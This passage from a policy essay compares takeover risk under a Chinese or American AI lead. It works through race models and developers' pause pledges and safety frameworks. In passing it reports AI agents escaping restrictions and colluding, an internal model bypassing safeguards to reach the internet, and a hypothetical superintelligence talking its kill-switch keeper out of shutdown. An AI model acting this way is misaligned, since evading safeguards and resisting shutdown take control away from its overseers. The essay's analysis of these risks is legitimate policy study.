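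Chinese readers can find plenty of support for this view in the news. Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates a *Global Times* article about fears among Anthropic's own researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Guancha, a Shanghai news site, published a translated interview with Hinton under the headline *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), or "China understands AI far more deeply than the American government does". In the interview, Hinton calls American AI essentially unregulated and describes agents that escaped their restrictions, conspired with one another and tried to break into another company's systems.

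These are reasonable grounds for worrying more about American laboratories today, but weaker grounds for expecting a Chinese winner to be safer, because a winner would itself be at the frontier and face the same dangers. The absence of Chinese whistleblowers is also hard to interpret. Chen Yuli, who finds none, also says the main blind spot of the Chinese system is the difficulty of verifying what companies do.

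### Whether the motive is enough

Wanting to control AI does not give the party the technical ability to do so. Shih expects officials to rely on an employee who is ready to unplug the system, which could help if the system cannot foresee or resist being unplugged. But Hinton, the best-known witness to Chinese officials' seriousness, argues in the Guancha interview that a kill switch needs a human keeper, and that a superintelligent AI would be far more persuasive than any person and would talk the keeper out of using it.

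However, the Chinese Communist Party could act earlier, when a system was worrying but not yet superintelligent, and it could forbid the next training run without understanding alignment. Hinton's objection also applies to shutting down American systems, so it is not a reason to prefer an American victory.

The American head start in alignment research is a harder objection to answer. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. That is a sensible plan for the country in second place, but if China took the lead, its developers would have nobody to copy, because they would be building systems that nobody had yet learned to align.

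The comparison with Chernobyl suggests that officials might not learn of a problem at all. Some Soviet specialists had known for years about a dangerous flaw in the type of reactor that exploded there in 1986, but nobody had properly warned the operators. If a Chinese AI model began to conceal its actions, the project's manager would have similar reasons to keep quiet. The evidence would be ambiguous, the leadership would want the project to succeed, and whoever raised a false alarm would take the blame. The June 2026 essay predicts that officials posted inside the company would ignore the problem or settle for a superficial fix.

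Shih's explanation of the party's mistakes is more favourable to the argument. He told Patel that experts have many ways to reach the top leaders, and that those who lecture the Politburo face real, unscripted questions. When Patel brought up the excesses of Zero-COVID, Shih blamed the party's refusal to give up any power, even to save lives. Stopping a rogue AI would protect the party's power, so if he is right, officials should want to hear bad news about AI and act on it.

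This works only as long as the party can do without the AI. Once the police, the censors and the army depend on a system, switching it off would reduce the party's power, which is the kind of sacrifice Shih says it avoids. A commenter on the June 2026 essay suggested that the party may well come to rely on AI in this way, because AI might enforce loyalty better than people can.

American companies can hide problems too. Li Yong points out that the people who best understand the risks work inside the companies, and that American regulators depend on whistleblowers, journalists, outside testers and courts to discover what the companies would rather not reveal. An official stationed inside a company could in principle find out sooner than any of these, though whether the official would recognise the problem depends on what the party has told them to look for.

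Teaching a model to obey political rules is different from aligning it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and can refer to preventing runaway AI or to protecting the regime. Sacks accepts that government review mainly checks whether models comply with censorship. A model with goals of its own could pass such a review by giving the answers the examiners wanted. Lee adds that Chinese developers worry more about content violations, which can ruin a business, than about distant catastrophes, so work on censorship may displace work on loss of control.

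But beyond acceptable answers, the party wants systems that carry out its orders in all circumstances. A system that really did so would not be misaligned, however repellent the orders. The party therefore has a selfish reason to fund alignment research, and officials who already inspect models before release could learn to test for hidden goals as well as forbidden opinions. The new framework covers agents that resist shutdown, which suggests that some officials see the need.

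A party this anxious about its power must also worry that America will reach superintelligence first. Shih says beating the United States in technology matters a great deal to Xi personally, and he expects the state to give DeepSeek all the help it can. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Chen Yixin's essay proposes stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology as the remedy, but neither it nor *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival recommends slowing down.

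The June 2026 essay responds that a country desperate to catch up would remove every constraint on AI development, whereas China has refused American chips and publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. These choices do show that speed is not China's only priority. They may also have seemed to sacrifice little, because a year's delay matters little if human-level AI arrives gradually. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect it to emerge that way, through robots and contact with the physical world, rather than through a sudden burst of software progress.

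The writer jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less reason to race, but also less reason to prepare for losing control of AI. They could change their minds quickly, and nobody knows whether they would then fear AI or America more.

### No worse, or safer

It takes much less to show that a Chinese victory would be no worse for takeover risk than to show that it would be safer. Let d be the chance that the winning developer builds a system that would escape if its government did nothing, and s the chance that the government would stop such a system in time. The takeover risk is then

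r = d(1 − s)

A Chinese victory is as safe as an American one if d_R(1 − s_R) equals d_H(1 − s_H), and safer if it is smaller. The earlier example figures for how often developers take safety precautions, and how much those precautions help, give d_H = 0.66 and d_R = 0.78. If the American government never intervened successfully, the Chinese government would have to do so about 15 percent of the time to make up for its less careful developers. If the American government succeeded 10 percent of the time, the Chinese government would have to succeed about 24 percent of the time.

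Even a state obsessed with control could miss those seemingly low bars, because s is the product of three probabilities: that officials find out about the danger, that they decide to stop the project, and that they succeed. Suppose the party would decide to stop 90 percent of the dangerous projects it heard about, but heard about only 40 percent of them and succeeded in only 40 percent of its attempts to stop them. Then s_R would be 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 14 percent, just short of even the lower bar. Shih's interview supports a high figure for the party's willingness to act, at least while stopping requires little sacrifice. It offers much less support for a high figure for the party's ability to detect the danger or stop the project.

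Whatever the party did, China would also be no worse if alignment proved either hopeless or effortless, because carelessness would then make no difference.

China would be safer only if its government were better than the American one at stopping dangerous projects, by enough to outweigh any difference between the developers. Its leaders would also have to look for escaping AI as keenly as they look for dissent, and for their own reasons. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, sees a precedent in climate change, which he thinks Chinese policymakers now sincerely regard as a serious problem after a turning point in the late 2000s. He argues that AI safety likewise has to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

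Even then, China might not win if it halted its best project for long enough to repair it. A halt makes a Chinese victory safer only if the halt is short or China has a large enough lead to win anyway.

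## The view that the closeness of the race matters more than who leads

Aschenbrenner's warning that a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety would apply to a Chinese developer as much as to an American one. Some people conclude that the length of the lead affects the risk of takeover more than the leader's nationality does.

People who hold this view treat a developer's lead as the time it has for extra safety work. Each week of delay for testing or alignment research shortens the lead by a week, and once the lead is gone, the developer can't be more careful without losing first place. Dario Amodei described a similar limit in September 2026, when he called on developers to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him as warning that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

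### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates both OpenAI and Anthropic, presents a formal version of this idea. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

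Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity expresses the disagreement about values as a number, so a reader who values their own side's future at 1 and the rival's at 0.6 has an enmity of 0.4.

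Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its enmity and on Δ, the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of a successful AI. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, so it has no reason to overtake as long as

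s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e and no more, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the gap is 0.3, so the leader's safety level is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, but standing aside is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could have won with just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get from standing aside. With a gap of only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

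Both teams would do better if they could commit to complete safety. With the gap of 0.3, the race is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the runner-up. Under such a commitment, the leader would still win, and the result would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the runner-up. Neither team can reach that outcome alone, because a leader that raised its safety without an agreement would give the runner-up a chance to overtake it.

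The model gives every team the same preferences, which rules out one team being more careful than another. Exchanging the two teams therefore leaves the risk unchanged, as this view would predict, but that isn't evidence for the view. The model is useful for showing that closeness alone can produce a high risk, even among teams that all want to avoid a disaster.

### Enmity, numbers and information

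The model also covers races in which teams know less about one another. It draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1. At that value, a team gains as much by abandoning all precautions as by moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

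| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in every column, because the more a team dislikes the prospect of a rival winning, the more danger it will accept to prevent it. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, since the runner-up in a crowded race tends to be closer behind. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

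Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has to cut safety, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader that can see it is far ahead has less need to cut safety.

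AI developers in 2026 are closest to the last column. They publish scores on shared benchmarks when they release a model, and outsiders rank the results. Keeping capabilities secret would be a risky remedy, though, since the paper warns that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need.

### Distrust of a rival's safety

Enmity in this model is dislike of a rival's successful AI, and the runner-up knows exactly how safe the leader is. Real developers have to guess. A small extension of the model shows what happens if they guess too low. Suppose the runner-up believes the leader's chance of success is only a fraction b of what it really is. Standing aside then seems to be worth b × s(1 − e), and the same steps as before give

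s = Δ / (1 − b(1 − e))

Distrust therefore has the same effect as extra enmity. In the two-team example, b = 0.6 raises the effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.7. The leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.43, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 57 percent. The lowest safety level at which the runner-up is willing to overtake falls from 0.3 to 0.13, so its AI would also be more dangerous if the leader stumbled. The leader did nothing to earn the suspicion, but its response makes its AI less safe, which partly confirms the suspicion.

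The same reasoning appears in arguments that a safety-minded company should keep racing. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. In his example, stopping alone is a bad bet for a developer that thinks things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds AI quickly, but only 60 percent if anyone else in the race does. This is correct if the developer's estimates are right, but every developer can estimate that it is safer than all the others, and at most one of them can be right.

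The feedback works between countries as well. An American who argues that Chinese laboratories are reckless gives American laboratories a reason to hurry, and a Chinese official who hears American companies described as out of control can conclude that Chinese companies should hurry too. Such accusations may still be necessary when they are true, but false or exaggerated ones create some of the danger they describe.

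This makes evidence about safety more valuable than evidence about capability. If a developer proves it is careful, it raises b and gives its rival a better reason to stand aside. Proving that it is only slightly ahead may instead lead the rival to speed up. System cards often contain both kinds of evidence.

### Why Chinese victories may look more dangerous

America is ahead in late 2026, so China would have to catch up before it could win. The race therefore becomes close in most futures where China wins, whereas America could win narrowly or by a wide margin. If close races are dangerous, this selection effect will make Chinese victories more dangerous on average, even if Chinese developers are exactly as careful as American ones.

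Suppose the race is equally likely to be comfortable or close. In a comfortable race America always wins, and the takeover risk is 0.3. In a close race each country wins half the time, and the risk is 0.6 whoever wins. All of China's victories come in close races, so the risk if China wins, r_R, is 0.6. Two-thirds of America's victories come in comfortable races and one-third in close ones, so the risk if America wins, r_H, is (2 × 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4.

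Takeover risk is then 20 percentage points higher when China wins, although by assumption the winner's nationality has no effect on it. Putting these two risks into the formula for the loss from a rival victory would give a large safety part. But replacing a Chinese winner with an American one in the same close race would not reduce the risk, while turning the close race into one with a comfortable lead would halve it.

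The effect applies to whichever country is behind. If Chinese developers led, most American victories would come in close races, and a reader in Beijing could wrongly blame American laboratories for the risks of a close race. China could also win comfortably, for instance if the American government halted its own companies for several years. On this view, a Chinese developer with that much time to spare would probably be safer than the American winner of a close race. A fair comparison of the two countries has to consider how each would behave with the same lead.

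### A longer or a shorter lead

Chip controls, protection against theft and deliberate delays mostly change how far apart America and China are, rather than which builds advanced AI. Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. America might well come first in all three cases, but by very different lengths of time.

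How a country lengthens its lead also matters. Slowing the rival gives the leader more time before anyone builds a dangerous system. If the leader speeds up instead, that system arrives sooner, and the rival may speed up too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but also accelerates the field.

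The closest rival to a leading American company is usually another American company. According to a passage StanislavKrym quotes from the same essay, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of Moonshot, it can spend only two months on safety before OpenAI catches up. Slowing Moonshot down doesn't give Anthropic more time unless the American companies slow down together.

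Amodei (2026) proposed a plan for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, so that others could check whether it kept its commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators are essential to the agreement among companies, because a company that can't verify its competitors' restraint is in the same position as a runner-up that distrusts the leader.

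Commentators disagree about how much the American companies could slow down without China. Abu Baker (2026) argued in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that a slowdown of about a month would not risk the lead, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin one without an international agreement. In a reply, a commenter measured the gap using Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, which reached a score on Epoch AI's index that an American model had first exceeded on 23 April, six months earlier.

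Subtracting the delay from that six-month gap may give the wrong answer. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer point out that Chinese models owe part of their capability to American ones. Chinese developers can use smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower that relies on these methods can catch up during a pause but will find it harder to take the lead, since it would have nothing better to copy. The gap that matters is the one that would exist if America slowed down, and its size depends heavily on whether American companies can stop distillation and theft.

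*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, gives a more optimistic estimate. Avi Parrack thinks America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, rather than its few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. At that speed, a laboratory that had given up six weeks of its lead could regain them in about seven.

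The record since 2023 gives reason for caution about that figure. If one country's laboratories really progressed almost twice as fast, its lead should have grown steadily, yet Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months. Copying could explain the discrepancy, and Parrack himself calls the lead illusory if China can steal or distil its way to the frontier overnight. He would use some of the time gained by slowing down to improve security, which would protect the lead that made slowing down possible.

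He also argues that a slower, steadier pace might be just as fast overall if it avoided problems like the failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release that have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. This is plausible for accidents that halt work, but the argument doesn't apply to a model that seems to behave well while having hidden goals, since a company that never noticed the problem would lose no time over it.

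### What safety costs

If safety precautions took very little time or money, even a narrow lead would leave enough room for them. The best-known argument that they are inexpensive is Alexander's estimate that safety testing would add 0.1 percent to the cost of training GPT-6, or 1 percent by insiders' estimates. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, he based the lower figure on the yearly budgets of two non-profits that test AI models, which he put at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research, and assumed a large company would need $25 million to do the same work.

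Alexander also guessed that the next round of rules, covering outside audits and checks on chip locations, might add another 1 percent to costs. America's tenfold advantage in computing power would then shrink to about 9.8 times. He thought a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years, so a 1 percent cost would shorten the lead by only two or three days.

These figures leave out a pause, slower development, and any research needed to fix problems the tests uncover. Anthropic's delay to its next model in late 2026 was at least six weeks, roughly fifteen times the upper figure of three days. Alexander allows that a rule might cost 10 percent and that there might be ten such rules. By the same conversion, one would use up two to four weeks of the present lead over China, and ten would use up five to ten months, or about all of it.

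The low estimate is a good answer to the claim that the testing laws of 2025 would let China win the race. But it is little guide to how long keeping control of a superintelligence would delay a developer, which nobody knows. If the delay is a few days, the closeness of the race hardly matters. If it is several years, neither country is likely to have a large enough lead to absorb it, and only an agreement to slow down together would help.

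### Whether a lead would be spent on safety

In the model, the leader always uses its whole lead for safety, because it has nothing else to use it for. A real company can also use a lead to win customers, raise money or get further ahead. The time it gains for safety is the length of its lead multiplied by the share it spends on safety. A developer that spends a tenth of a twelve-month lead on safety gains about five weeks, less than one that spends half of a three-month lead. The closeness of the race limits how much time is available, but the winner's character still matters on this view because the leader decides how much of that time goes to safety.

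Events in the autumn of 2026 provided some evidence that American developers will give up part of a lead for safety. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission.

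Dearnaley suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had become less worried about Chinese competition because they had made distillation harder and Chinese companies had begun to fall behind. If so, the delays are an example of a longer lead making developers more cautious. But OpenAI slowed down after an accident, and both companies had just been through months of public alarm, so it is hard to tell how much the lead contributed.

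Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that faking such a public delay would probably provoke a whistleblower. That is reasonable, but a whistleblower would have nothing to expose if the delay was real and barely slowed Anthropic's progress. The transfer of 100 employees is better evidence that the delay did slow it, because those people would otherwise have been making models more capable.

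Critics of the companies doubt that restraint will last once it becomes expensive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to go public. He does not think the industry should police itself. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Of these, only foreign competition would ease if China fell further behind.

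Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading by example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set the example, so it is racing towards superintelligence as well. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

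The benefit of a lead also depends on when the developer uses it to slow down. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to wait until slowing down is most useful, but a developer could easily use the same argument to put it off forever, since the next model will always be more informative than the current one.

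### Support for a pause if others pause

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's conditions, which are that several large companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, must stop at the same time under rules that everyone can verify. Chan and O'Brien's *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a ‘Pause’ in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that democratic governments must set the rules, rather than companies acting alone.

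OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause within days of Anthropic doing so, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that every offer depended on others stopping as well and that no company promised to go first. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Meanwhile, some companies were weakening earlier promises to pause even if others did not.

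In September, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that this would let adversaries catch up, and challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they meant it. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The same day, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still wanted to slow it down. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later Amodei said he would support a verifiable global pause that included China.

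These conditions make sense in the race model, where a team that raises its safety too far on its own loses to a less careful rival. But a promise to pause if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until everyone else agrees, so it is weak evidence of how much of a lead the company would give up. In the model, a leader can also be more careful without any agreement, up to the limit set by its lead. A company that is six months ahead of China and has an understanding with its American competitors could pause for a month or two before it needed China's agreement.

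## What American and Chinese developers have promised

The offers to pause came mostly in essays and interviews, but developers have also published more specific promises about which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. American companies have published far more detailed promises than Chinese companies have, though several of the American promises let a company do less if its competitors do less.

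### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, each company agreed to assess its models' risks at every stage of their life, set thresholds for unacceptable risks, explain how it would stay below them, and keep investing in its ability to test. If a company cannot reduce the risk far enough, it must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted by MLex (2025). Companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which the organisers expected before the next summit in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

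Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies, and thinks their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested. More Chinese companies, including MiniMax, had joined by February 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba still had not signed by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

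By December 2025, the Seoul commitments had twenty signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from China. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their Seoul promises, and called compliance elsewhere patchy. The French company Mistral, for example, signed at Seoul but still had no full framework in mid-2026.

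In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented, but its July 2026 index, which uses evidence up to 3 June, lists Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek as having no published framework. METR's list supports the later finding. No Chinese company appears to have published one since June, although a document available only in Chinese could attract little attention abroad.

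### Chinese industry pledges

China's AI Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of the industry ministry, announced its own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu. Singer compared the text with the Seoul commitments and found the same promises in similar and sometimes identical language. Signatories of both agree to attack their own models to find severe dangers, disclose what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal bodies responsible for safety. The Chinese text goes further on the security of data and infrastructure, and includes a line on open-source models.

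But it does not emphasise setting red lines and deciding in advance what to do when a model reaches one, which Singer considers the core of the Seoul text. He suggests that the Chinese government wanted to reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown, and that red lines may have looked too restrictive. A company that has set no red lines can test a model thoroughly, find something alarming and still release the model without clearly breaking its commitments.

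The alliance's closeness to the state gives its pledges some weight that purely private ones would lack. Singer points out that its recommendations and an earlier industry pledge, from 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A vague pledge in China may therefore later become a binding rule.

In July 2025 the pledges came up again at a conference in Shanghai, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents China in international AI safety discussions. Elmgren and colleagues describe a second round of commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, and note that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. A reader commenting on their article calls this misleading, saying that the "second round" was only a plan for future work that companies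 had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first commitments. If so, DeepSeek's absence doesn't show that it had lost interest. But a company that discloses its current practices has not thereby committed to how it will handle a dangerous model.

In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed further commitments on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China mentions the commitments but does not name the companies or give the terms. The alliance was therefore working on agents before OpenClaw, a popular agent program, spread through China and prompted a series of official warnings.

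The most detailed Chinese document is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets out a process for monitoring and managing these risks. In a companion study, the two organisations applied it to Chinese and foreign models, using test software from the British government's AI Security Institute. Elmgren and colleagues consider this a significant step, because Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to dangers such as strategic deception by AI.

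No commercial developer appears to have adopted the Shanghai framework, even though it gives Chinese companies, which lack published frameworks of their own, an example to follow in their own language. The framework may still influence these companies indirectly, because the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, has chaired the working group on AI safety at China's main standards body since March 2026.

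### The American frameworks

American frameworks mostly follow the same plan. Each company names some dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, tests its models against them, and lists the protections it needs once a model crosses a threshold. The frameworks differ most in what happens if the protections aren't ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several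 months.

OpenAI runs automated tests before releasing a model and can follow them with slower studies that involve outside experts. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

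Google DeepMind promises less about development. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical" levels for help with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and some lower "tracked" levels. The company's tests include alarms meant to go off before a model reaches a critical level. A model that reaches one needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before release or risky internal use. For further development, Google DeepMind requires only that the model's parameters be adequately secured.

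Google DeepMind has also changed how its safety framework handles misalignment. METR quotes a September 2025 version with a separate set of critical levels for misalignment. The April 2026 version instead has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, the abilities a model would need to evade supervision. Tracked levels do not require a safety case. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside the company, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

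The version of Meta's framework that METR quoted in December 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In it, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached a critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control. But the Future of Life Institute lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

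xAI, unusually, names loss of control as one of its two main risks and sets numerical thresholds for it. However, METR found no conditions under which xAI would stop development, and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A model could fail xAI's tests without the framework requiring anyone to act.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pause

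Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety requirements, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

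An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that earlier versions had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that the commitments were firmer. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to its commitments. Both accounts can be true, since the written policy allowed for revision but people outside the company came away believing it was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting the change openly, but says the company now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself.

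The timing of Anthropic's policy change gives some reason for suspicion. Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that its new model did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the main misalignment risks. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy. But Anthropic had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of the new model sabotaging its work, although the threshold did not require one.

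Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy addresses misalignment more directly than those of the other American companies, with a threshold for AI systems that have enough access, autonomy and skill at deception to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Another threshold, for automated research, is crossed when a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or when AI doubles the rate of progress. If a normal year made models nine times as strong by Anthropic's measure, a year at the doubled rate would make them 81 times as strong.

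At that point, Anthropic promises to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models for bad tendencies and try to make its security much stronger. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own, but does not promise to do so itself. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve. It must get an outside review only if a model has crossed the automation threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, asks for one.

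Anthropic replaced the old pause with three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If it has, or will soon have, a model past the automation threshold and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.
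- If a competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

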